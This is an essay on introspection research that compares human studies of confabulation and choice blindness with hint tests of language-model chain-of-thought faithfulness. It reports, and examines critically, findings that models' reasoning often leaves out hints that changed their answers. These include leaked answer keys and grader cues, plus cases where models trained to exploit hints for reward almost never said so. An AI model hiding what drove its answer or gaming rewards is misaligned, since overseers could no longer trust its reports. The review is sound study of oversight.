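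A false claim of influence is harder to prove than a false denial. An experimenter can show that a cue had an effect, but she can't show that it had none, only that any effect was too small for her to detect. About half of the 152 Updike readers read the crib passage, and groups of about 76 are too small to rule out a slight increase in emotional impact. The readers who said the passage increased the impact did not have to say by how much.

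Opposite effects on different readers could also have cancelled out, but that can't easily explain how the 86 per cent who said the crib had increased the impact could have been right. If it had raised each of their ratings by half a point on the seven-point scale, the ratings of the other 14 per cent would have had to fall by about three points each to cancel the rise. Either most of the readers were wrong or the increases were tiny.

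*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's data are undermined by demand characteristics, the features of an experiment that suggest to participants what the experimenter expects. The objection is strong for the noise, because an experimenter who apologises for it and then asks whether it affected you strongly hints that it might have. But she made the same apology for the blurred picture, and most viewers said the blur had not affected them. A wish to agree with the experimenter also cannot explain the stocking results, because the interviewers suggested the true cause and people rejected it.

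A study needs to measure both how often people deny real influences and how often they claim false ones. Someone who says yes to every suggested influence will never deny a real one but will claim every false one, and someone who always says no will make the opposite error. A low rate of denial therefore means little unless we also know how the same person answers when the cue had no effect. The letter wheel provided that check in the pain trial, but a hint test that counts only the influences a model leaves out does not include one.

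### Noticing a bias and keeping it

Participants in the earlier studies answered once or a few times. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) had 64 people make 288 choices each and asked them about influence after every choice. Each time, participants saw six red or blue squares and had to work out which colour was correct. A percentage above each square gave the chance that it showed the correct colour. The researchers told participants that a square marked 50 per cent was no better than a coin flip.

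After each choice, participants rated how squares of one reliability level had influenced it. The scale ran from choosing the opposite colour to following the squares, with no influence in between. The computer picked the reliability level at random, so participants could not know in advance which squares they would rate.

Participants should have ignored the coin-flip squares, but they chose blue more often when more of these squares were blue. Ota and colleagues estimate that people treated the squares as about 60 per cent reliable. People also rated the coin-flip squares as more influential when more of them agreed with the choice. The ratings rose faster for more reliable squares, with slopes of 2.1 for squares marked 50 per cent, 3.3 for 55 per cent and 5.4 for 65 per cent. These reports varied with the influence, unlike the reports in the unpublished anchoring study.

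Ota and colleagues conclude that people were aware of their bias. But a participant, or someone watching her, could have produced the same ratings by remembering that she had chosen blue and that most of the coin-flip squares were blue. Even a person who ignored the coin-flip squares would choose their majority colour on many trials by chance, and would then seem to report an influence.

The study's other results on this point are mixed. In one of the two experiments but not the other, people whom the coin-flip squares had swayed more gave those squares ratings that depended more strongly on the squares' colours. Ota and colleagues also built a model that defines influence as the change in the probability of a choice when the squares are left out. It matched the ratings well overall but did not fully account for the influence people reported from the coin-flip squares. People may have been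 right that these squares swayed them but overstated how much.

If the reports were even roughly right, people noticed a bias and kept choosing the same way, which may have been sensible. When the informative squares were evenly balanced, a coin flip was as good a way to decide as any, and Ota and colleagues suggest that some participants used the coin-flip squares to break the tie. People who gave these squares more weight were no less accurate in the experiment whose other squares were usually right, but they were less accurate in the experiment whose other squares were usually wrong. People evidently don't always correct for an influence they can report, although Nisbett and Wilson argued that shoppers who knew about the effect of position would have corrected for it.

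These participants had advantages the stocking shoppers and the phone-book guessers lacked. The screen showed how reliable each source was, and after the first trial they knew a question about influence would follow. The question may have changed how they chose. They gave more weight to the squares at the start of each sequence than did people who saw the same kinds of squares but never rated their influence. Their reports may therefore describe a more careful way of choosing than people use when they don't expect to be asked about their choices.

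## A hint during problem solving: people with two cords, models with a leaked answer

The cues so far shifted a preference or an estimate, often only slightly. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier gave people a much stronger cue, a hint that solved a problem they were stuck on, and then asked how they had got the idea. Researchers test language models with hints in much the same way, except that the hint usually states an answer.

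### Two cords

Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Maier. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a laboratory strewn with poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. Maier asked each participant to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Participants found some solutions easily, such as lengthening a cord with an extension cord. After each solution, Maier told the participant to do it a different way.

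Most people could not find the last solution on their own. When a participant had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords moving as he wandered around the room. Within 45 seconds, the participant typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, ran to the other cord and waited for the first to come within reach.

Maier immediately asked participants how they had come up with the idea. Some said "It just dawned on me," and others said it was the only thing left to try. A psychology professor who took part described thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees, and said the picture and the solution had appeared together. Slightly less than a third of participants mentioned the moving cord and said they had used it, and they did so only after persistent probing.

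People who say "It just dawned on me" leave out the cause but don't give a false one. Nisbett and Wilson note that mathematicians and writers often talk this way about their best ideas. Henri Poincaré remembered a result coming to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, with nothing in his earlier thoughts seeming to lead up to it. The professor's report about monkeys is harder to classify. The swinging cord may have made the professor think of monkeys, which may then have suggested the pendulum. In that case, the report was true but left out the first step. Or the professor may have added the monkeys afterwards.

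Maier also gave some participants a false hint before the real one. He twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help people solve the problem. All of these participants said the twirling weight had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson infer that even the people who correctly named the real hint may not have identified it through introspection, because those who saw both hints credited the false one. This fits their theory, since a weight on a cord looks more like the finished solution than a bare cord does.

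The inference isn't conclusive. The decoy didn't help on its own, but seeing a weight on a cord might have helped people make use of the swinging cord they saw next. If so, people who credited the weight were partly right, though still wrong to deny that the swinging cord helped. Also, if people who saw two hints credited the wrong one, it doesn't follow that people who saw only one were guessing. Nisbett and Wilson don't say how many people saw both. They admit that the evidence comes from a single kind of problem, a spatial one, and that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

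### Turning the test on models

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In one test, the prompt began with worked examples whose right answer was always "A". This made the models more likely to answer "A" on new questions, but their chains of thought justified that answer without mentioning the pattern. Like the stocking shoppers, the models favoured an option because of its position but explained the choice by the option's merits.

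In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a score on this idea in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. The score is a simple fraction:

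*answers that switched to the hinted option and whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option*

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeats the test on other models, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omission. When the researchers used training that led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

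Maier could give each person the cord problem afresh only once, so he couldn't know who would have thought of the pendulum without the hint. But a model can answer the same question afresh both with and without the hint, so a researcher can identify the individual answers that changed.

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so some will switch to the hinted option by chance. Switches to other options help estimate how many. Suppose a researcher adds a hint to 100 questions with four options each. Twenty answers switch to the hinted option, and four switch to one of the two remaining options. If chance switches are equally likely to land on any option, those four amount to about two per option, so about two of the 20 switches to the hinted option were probably due to chance as well. If nine of the 20 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the raw acknowledgement rate is 45 per cent.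 Excluding the two chance switches raises it to nine out of 18, or 50 per cent.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint reordered the options to put the wrong answer first. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the main analysis. The other five were sentences or labels in the prompt, and they moved 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Young ran the models at their least random setting and counted every such move as an effect of the hint.

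Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint to reach its answer. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", then passed the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The two methods often disagreed.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
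| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

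The phrase search and the judge's ratings differ most for the professor. The search suggests that the models nearly always mentioned him, but the judge classified the reasoning as relying on him only about half the time. A chain of thought can include the professor's opinion and a statement that the model will work the problem out independently, and then arrive at his answer. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's students remembered learning "ocean-moon" but didn't give it as a reason for saying "Tide".

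Acknowledging a hint means naming it as an influence, so the judge's stricter question is the better one. It's less clear that the judge answered it correctly. Young compared the automated methods with each other but not with human readers, and for the professor hint the methods agreed barely more than they would by chance.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) uses a looser definition, counting a response as acknowledging the hint if it contains any of a list of words and phrases, including "observe" and "note that". A response that ignored the hint could easily contain one of these.

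A model's measured acknowledgement rate can depend as much on the test as on the model. Young's judge put DeepSeek-R1's rate at 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, later updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. Across the 12 models, the judge's rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and were not strongly related to model size.

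### Thinking text and final answers

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, often called the thinking text, and then a final answer for the user. Young also searched each part separately for words connected with the hint. On average, about 87.5 per cent of the thinking texts contained such words, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. These are the rates for the eight models whose separate figures Young gives in full:

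| Model | Thinking text acknowledges the hint, by the single judge | Hint words in thinking text | Hint words in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
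| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) credits these averages to Yüksel and colleagues, but the main title, number of models and both percentages it gives match those of Young's paper.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measures a similar gap in 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. Models mentioned the hint only in the thinking text in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both the thinking text and the final answer in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. They mentioned it only in the final answer in 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 4 per cent if mentions in the two places had been unrelated.

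The figures don't show that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their output, as Young suggests. A matching word shows that the text mentioned the hint, not that it named the hint as a cause. The prompt also told the models to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them, so a model that left out the hint was not necessarily hiding it. The models that often mentioned the hint in their final answers may simply have written longer answers. Whatever the reason for an omission, a reader who sees only the final answer won't see the hint.

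Jeripity Venkata's own experiment gives a little independent support for the idea that the thinking text reveals more. Models read documents that contradicted what they had learned in training, and sometimes a model reached opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. In those cases, the two thinking texts differed from each other more than the two explanations shown to the user did. But there were only 23 such cases, and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accounted for the effect.

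### A leaked answer and a doctor's question

With multiple-choice questions, a model can pick the hinted option without showing any working. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) instead used problems with free answers and told two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, to write out every step of their reasoning. One hint was a line headed "restricted data" that contained the answer and a request for a research assistant to delete the line before prompting the model.

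On problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 17 of 97 usable answers right without a hint. With the correct answer leaked, it got 68 of 96 right, so the leak accounted for about 51 of them. Three of the 96 chains of thought mentioned the leak. Three out of 51 would be an awareness ratio of about 6 per cent, well below the share of Maier's participants who eventually named the moving cord.

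Marioriyad and colleagues suspect that training has taught models not to disclose their use of privileged information. This may be part of the explanation, since the leaked line was labeled as not meant for the model. But GPT-4o mentioned the hint almost as rarely when the prompt openly attributed the correct answer to a professor. In that condition, it got 46 of 96 problems right, and four chains of thought mentioned the hint.

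Gemini 2 Flash mentioned the hint far more often when it had to work out the answer from it. When the prompt stated the professor's answer outright, the model never mentioned it, although it got 67 of 71 problems right. When the professor gave a short sum that worked out to the answer, 57 of 73 chains of thought mentioned the sum, but the number of correct answers rose only from 50 to 55 out of 73. The sum seems to have come up far more often than it changed the result, perhaps because the model wrote out the calculation as a check. Judged by mentions alone, Gemini would appear most open about the sum, even though that hint helped it least.

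In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave models current in 2025 100 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, and added a line saying that a particular option was correct. When the hinted option was wrong, Claude 4.1 Opus switched to it on 77 per cent of the questions, ChatGPT-5 on 72 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 82 per cent. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 per cent of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

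Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of its 100 explanations, but 23 of the 100 were for questions where the hint didn't change its answer. If Claude mentioned the hint in all 23, it did so for only 28 of the 77 changed answers, or 36 per cent. If all 51 mentions came with changed answers, the rate was 66 per cent. Claude followed the wrong hint about as often as the others did, so a model can acknowledge a bad influence without resisting it. Some participants in the coloured-squares experiment seemed to do the same.

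Afolabi and colleagues also tried a version of the "always A" test, with the correct answer to every example in position B. When B was wrong on the new question, the models chose it only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, and none of their explanations mentioned position. The explanations were accurate to leave it out, because position had almost no effect. Newer models may be less prone to this bias, or the questions may have been too easy for it to matter.

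### Is silence unfaithful or only incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating every omitted hint as a sign of unfaithfulness. Much of a model's computation happens in parallel, and a few sentences can only summarise it. A summary may omit something and still correctly describe part of what happened, which they call incompleteness.

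The researchers first ran the usual hint test on three small models. When a model switched its answer, its chain of thought didn't mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. They then looked for signs that these chains of thought had still helped produce the answers.

In one check, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so the text had affected those answers. But when 20 per cent of answers change, four in five stay the same without the explanation. Afolabi and colleagues found something similar when they had models quote the part of a medical question that supported each step of their reasoning. Blanking out one of these passages changed the answer only about 10 per cent of the time, though other clues in the question may have been enough to produce the same answer.

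Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. They measure how likely the model is to give the hinted answer in three situations:

- the original question, with the reasoning the model wrote for it
- the question with the hint added, but with the old reasoning
- the original question, with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint

The direct effect is the rise from the first situation to the second, and the indirect effect, which works through the reasoning text, is the rise from the first to the third. If the model gives the hinted answer 10 per cent of the time in the first situation, 30 per cent with the hint alone and 35 per cent with the new reasoning alone, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25.

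With the professor hint, the three small models showed an indirect effect on every set of questions, even though the researchers used only reasoning that did not mention the professor. This effect was often about as large as the direct effect. When the answer was in the metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, which suggests the reasoning was closer to an afterthought.

These results show that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint can still help produce the answer, but not that it is a good explanation. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write an argument for his answer, and the argument then makes that answer more likely, the argument is a real cause. A reader will still think the argument came from the question rather than from the professor's opinion. The psychology professor in Maier's study may have been in the same position, if imagining monkeys really did lead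 to the pendulum solution.

Part of the dispute is about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues want a faithful explanation to identify the causally important factors, and a hint that changed the answer is surely one of them. Zaman and Srivastava ask only that the text match some of the computation behind the decision. "It just dawned on me" fails the stricter definition but contains nothing false. The decoy reports fail both definitions, because the people who gave them denied a real cause.

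### Sampling until the hint appears

Zaman and Srivastava also measure how often a hint appears when a model gets several attempts at an explanation. They reason that if the model omits the hint only because it is summarising, some of its other explanations should include it, but if the model is unfaithful, more attempts shouldn't make the hint more likely to appear.

For each question, they generate 128 responses. They keep the *n* responses that switched to the hinted answer and count the *c* whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* responses drawn from the *n* acknowledges it:

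*faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*, so the fraction is the probability that all *k* are silent. The published figure is an average over questions.

With the professor hint, Google's small Gemma 3 4B came close to 90 per cent at 16 attempts, while two small Llama models stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts made little difference to any of these three models when the hint was metadata or black squares marking the answer. A larger reasoning model, Qwen 3 32B, improved steadily with all three hints, but most with the professor hint.

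However, a rising curve is weak evidence for incompleteness. Suppose 100 responses switched to the hinted answer and only ten acknowledge the hint. If we pick one of these 100 at random, we find an acknowledgement 10 per cent of the time. If we pick 16, we find at least one 84 per cent of the time, although the explanations are no better. Any model that sometimes mentions the hint will produce a rising curve, whatever the reason it leaves the hint out the rest of the time.

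Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that their measure picks out lucky runs. They reply that luck would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, so the nearly flat curves for metadata and black squares count against the objection. But if only one response in 1,000 mentions the metadata, 16 attempts will include a mention less than 2 per cent of the time. The curves could differ simply because models mention professors more often than metadata, and that wouldn't tell us why a particular explanation left out the hint.

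The measure is also sensitive to errors in spotting acknowledgements, because one false alarm among 16 responses counts as a success. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge and agreed with it 80 per cent of the time when they read the texts themselves. Only 36 per cent of the texts it marked as acknowledging the hint really did, and it found only 31 per cent of those that did. If all three figures come from the same sample, the judge wrongly marked about one in ten of the texts that didn't acknowledge the hint. At that rate, a set of 16 such texts would produce at least one false alarm more than 80 per cent of the time. The nearly flat curves show that false alarms can't have been that common with every hint, but they may have inflated the results for the professor. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests on texts that contained no hint words and reached the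 same conclusions, but they don't report doing this for faithful@k.

Extra attempts are a little like Maier's persistent probing, which also raised the number of people who named the hint. But Maier kept asking the same person about one solution, while each new response from a model is a new attempt at the problem. If a later chain of thought names the professor, it explains the later answer, not an earlier one whose chain of thought left the professor out. For a user who receives only one explanation, faithful@1 is the relevant measure.

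### Maier's participants beside the models

The percentages from Maier's experiment and the hint tests are hard to compare because the studies, though similar, differ in almost every way that affects those percentages.

| | Maier's participants | Models in hint tests |
|---|---|---|
| The hint | A movement that suggested a method | Usually the answer itself, in words |
| The request | Say how the idea came, then answer persistent questions | Answer the question, often with written reasoning |
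| Timing of the report | Just after the solution | Usually before the final answer |
| The cases that count | People who saw the cord move and found the pendulum solution | Usually answers that switched to the hinted option |
| Acknowledgement | Slightly less than a third, after probing | From none of 71 responses (Gemini 2 Flash with a professor's plainly stated answer) to 89.9% of switched answers (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |
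| Denial | Everyone who had also seen the decoy | Not measured, because nobody asked |

Probing raised the human figure above what a model's test would have given. A chain of thought is better compared with what Maier's participants said at first, but Nisbett and Wilson don't report how many mentioned the cord then. Their examples suggest that few did. If so, most of the models in Young's study acknowledged their hints more often than people did, while GPT-4o acknowledged a leaked answer about as rarely as people mentioned the cord.

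The models also had an easier task in some ways. The hint was in words and remained in the prompt while they wrote. Maier's participants had to notice a casual movement, recognise its importance and remember it after an exciting half-minute. Some may never have noticed that Maier touched the cord. A chain of thought written before the answer is also closer to thinking aloud than to an interview afterwards.

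The biggest gap in the model studies is that they don't test whether a model would deny the hint's influence. Maier's participants who had seen the decoy denied that the real hint had helped them, which is worse than failing to mention it. The hint tests described here end once the model has answered. Researchers could then ask the model whether the professor's opinion affected its answer. They could also add a useless hint, as Maier did, to see whether the model credits that instead.

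No study seems to have given people and models the same hint test. Multiple-choice questions would work better for this than Maier's problem, because his experiment is famous and a model has probably read the solution. Researchers could give both groups the same questions, with a professor's opinion attached for a random half. Both groups would write out their reasoning before answering, then say what had influenced them. The same readers could mark all the explanations without knowing which came from people. Researchers would still have to estimate how many people were influenced from the difference between the two halves, so they should estimate the models' rate in the same way.

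## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

When a researcher gives people a hint, she can usually estimate only how many of them it influenced, so she can't show that a particular person's explanation is wrong. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by secretly swapping what people had chosen for something else. For example, a man might pick a photograph of a blonde woman, receive one of a dark-haired woman instead, and say he chose her for her dark hair. The researchers can tell without a control group that his explanation is false, because the woman he picked was blonde.

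### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of black-and-white photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter had hidden a card with the opposite face behind each photograph. When the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the pictures down, slid the hidden card across the table and covered the other one with his sleeve. After about two seconds in which no face was visible, the participant picked up the card and explained the choice. Each participant judged 15 pairs and explained six choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped.

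The experimenter fumbled the trick with two people, who saw how it worked, so the researchers excluded them. The other 118 went through 354 swaps in total and immediately noticed 46 of them (13 per cent). That percentage is a share of swaps, not people, and the 46 could have come from between 16 and 46 participants.

After the experiment, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed something pick out the swapped photographs. Counting these later detections brought the total detection rate to 26 per cent. Someone who catches one swap will watch for the next, so the researchers also calculated the rates excluding all trials after a person's first detection. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) gives these corrected rates as about 8 per cent for immediate detections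 and 20 per cent when later detections are included.

People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then they immediately noticed no more than 27 per cent. The similarity of the two faces did not affect how many swaps they noticed.

Raters who didn't know which choices were real found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of real and swapped choices. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but did so in only 5 per cent of those explanations. However, the explanations averaged only 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, or about half a dozen words, so a difference would have been hard to see.

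Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

### Noticing and saying nothing

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed some swaps but kept quiet to avoid suggesting that the experimenter had made a mistake or cheated. When the researchers described such an experiment to the participants who had shown no sign of noticing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed a swap. People who had just noticed one and kept quiet would be unlikely to say this.

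Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested more directly whether people notice swaps without saying so. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at once. After the researchers explained the trick, participants looked through all the pairs and tried to pick out the swapped ones. In total, they either reported at once or later identified 92 per cent of the swaps.

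Ten people never objected, but they later identified almost seven of their eight swaps on average. Nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen, so they knew they were defending a choice they hadn't made. They weren't confabulating, because people who confabulate believe what they are saying.

Participants' pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at pictures they had chosen, even when they didn't object to the swap. Pupils widen with surprise, but they may also widen with mental effort, the explanation given in an earlier study for the same result. So what participants could identify afterwards is better evidence that they had noticed the swaps.

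This evidence is weaker for black-and-white faces like those in the Swedish study. In a second experiment, 23 people reported 60 per cent of swaps immediately and 72 per cent in total. They later picked out 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported, but also wrongly picked about 9 per cent of the unswapped pairs. They picked out only 53 per cent of the swaps they had reported. If they remembered silently noticed swaps equally well, they had noticed a little under half of the swaps they did not report.

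That estimate may not apply to the card trick. A person at a computer can blame the swap on pressing the wrong key, which isn't a plausible explanation for someone who has just pointed at a face. Eight swaps also give people more chances to become suspicious than three do. With the colour photographs, only ten of the 41 participants objected to the first swap, although 31 could identify it later. The Swedish figure of 87 per cent unnoticed probably includes some swaps that people noticed but didn't mention, but nobody knows how many.

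Researchers have since reported choice blindness for jams, smells, moral opinions and financial choices. How often people notice a swap depends heavily on what they are choosing. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that participants in one study of moral opinions immediately noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85 per cent of swaps, and another in which people answering questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, noticed almost all of them. A low detection rate for strangers' faces is therefore weak evidence about how often people notice swaps in choices that matter to them.

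### From one false reason to all reasons

Because the explanations of real and swapped choices were so similar, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm, and that researchers should have to argue for the truth of any explanation, even one of a real choice.

The similarity is weak support for this. Someone who remembers seeing a car crash and someone who only read about it may describe it with equal confidence and detail. The raters measured only the qualities of the explanations, which don't show where the explanations came from. When people explained a real choice, the raters couldn't have told true explanations from invented ones, because the face each person held was also the one he had chosen.

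Looking at a chosen photograph again is normally a sensible way to work out why one chose it, but the swap also makes this method fail. Suppose a man picks a smiling face because he likes women who smile. When he looks at the photograph again, he will see the smile and give the right reason, even though he has inferred it rather than found it by introspection. If someone swaps the photograph, the same method gives him a false reason. The experiment therefore shows that people can construct reasons from whatever is in front of them. It doesn't show how often they do so when nobody has swapped anything, or how often those reasons are wrong.

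Some people may also come to prefer the face they are given. In a computer version of the experiment, reported in *Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006), people given a surprise memory test tended to remember the substituted picture as the one they had originally preferred. If someone now likes the dark-haired woman, "I like her hair" is a true reason for liking her, even though her hair did not cause the earlier choice.

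Noticing a swap and knowing the cause of a choice are different abilities. A shopper might object if someone handed her the wrong nightgown and still not know that she had picked hers because it was on the right. The share of swaps that people missed, 87 per cent, therefore can't serve as a human baseline for the share of hints that models leave out of their explanations.

Still, Nisbett and Wilson's critics would find results from this method harder to dispute than those of the stocking study. When someone praises a feature that the face he chose didn't have, critics can't defend his explanation as a report of the immediate cause of his choice. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present the method as a way to revive research that many people cited but nobody continued.

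### A long interview with the photograph face down

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people might report more accurately with coaching. Petitmengin and colleagues tried this with 30 management and engineering students, using the Swedish photographs and the card trick. For two of the three swapped choices, they gave the student the card and asked why he had chosen that face. For the third, they left the card face down and interviewed him for 17 to 45 minutes before showing it to him.

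The interviewer first asked the student to return in his mind to the moment he first saw the pair. She then asked what he had looked at, what happened next and how he had known he had decided. She never asked why, because the researchers think this question leads people to justify a choice instead of describing it. Whenever he drifted into generalities, she brought him back to that moment. She also asked him several times to picture the faces again.

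| When the student identified the swap | After the long interview | After the usual question |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the photograph | 8 | 5 |
| Without hesitation, just before or after the researchers revealed the trick | 9 | 4 |
| Later, with more prompting or less certainty | 3 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 32 |
| Total swaps | 25 | 48 |

Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80 per cent) after the interview, compared with 16 of 48 (33 per cent) after the usual question. The method section gives the totals as 24 and 46, which hardly affects the comparison. Most of these detections came late. After the interview, 32 per cent of students objected when they turned the card over, compared with 10 per cent after the usual question.

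Petitmengin and colleagues answer several objections. The students couldn't have studied the faces harder to prepare for the interview, because they didn't know which choice it would follow. They also spent slightly less time on the choices it followed, an average of 2.9 seconds against 3.5. The long delay before they saw the card should have made detection harder. The researchers conclude that the students who heard the usual question still had the memory but didn't call it up, because they could comment on the photograph in front of them instead.

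A more serious problem is that the interviewer knew she was discussing a swapped choice. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the transcripts confirm she never suggested anything about the faces, and that a second person would have changed the conditions of the trick. They add that helping people to remember was the whole purpose of the interview. But transcripts don't record facial expressions, and a colleague unaware of the swap could have taken over the interview once the card was face down.

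As the researchers describe the design, every long interview also followed a swap. After half an hour of questions about one photograph, a student might suspect that something was wrong with it. We can't tell how many would have rejected a photograph they had really chosen, because no long interview was about one.

Even if the interview did improve memory, it's unclear whether it improved anything else. The interviews produced far more detail than the usual question, averaging 2,900 words against 208. Some students described laying one face over the other like tracing paper. Others said they imagined saying hello to the woman and felt themselves step back. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that because the students remembered the moment of choice well enough to detect the swap, their descriptions of how they chose are reliable too.

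A student can remember a face correctly and still be wrong about what made him prefer it. The researchers suggest comparing what people say about where they looked with recordings of their eye movements. That would be a good check on the order of events, but it wouldn't show whether the smile or the hair determined the choice. To find that out, an experimenter would have to vary the smile and see whether the choices changed.

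### Annotators who got the wrong text

Companies that build language models pay annotators to say which of two responses is better, and train the models on these judgments. Wu turned this work into a choice-blindness test. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify choosing it. They couldn't look back at the pair.

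Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, which left 91 per cent undetected. All 18 objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 missed every swap. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The page then showed the other answer instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

But most of the justifications weren't like this one. Language models sorted them by which response they described, and Wu checked the results.

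| What the justification showed | Number | Share of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| The participant objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| It described the response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| It described the substituted response | 42 | 21% |
| It was too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

So participants clearly defended the substituted text in only about one case in five. Of the 111 justifications for unnoticed swaps that could be matched to a response, 69 described the original choice. Wu sees these as a sign of implicit detection. Participants may instead have remembered why they had chosen a response and written that down without reading the page. In that case, they missed the swap because they were giving their own reasons from memory, which is nearly the opposite of confabulating.

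Nine of the people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. With the 11 who had objected at least once, that makes 20 people, or 40 per cent, who showed some awareness of it. Wu says silent detection makes no practical difference to a company that only collects the annotators' choices. But the participants had already made those choices when the swap occurred, so their failure to object doesn't show that the choices were poor. Whether they missed the swap or noticed it and kept quiet also matters a great deal to the question of what people know about themselves.

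Many of them may not have cared much which response won. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

### Models that accepted a choice they had not made

Wu then tested 15 language models from 2024 and 2025 as judges, using 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and explained why. In the next message, Wu wrote as if the model had chosen the other response ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. In a control condition, Wu named the response the model had chosen.

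Nine of the 15 models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 per cent. In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 such statements. In the remaining case, it first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same response as focused and clear after the false statement.

The model could compare the false statement with the text, because its answer and both responses were still in the conversation. The annotators had only one response on the screen and had to rely on memory, so the models' low rates don't mean that models know their own choices better than people do. In a fair comparison, annotators would see both responses and their own written reasons while they answered, and most would presumably notice the mistake.

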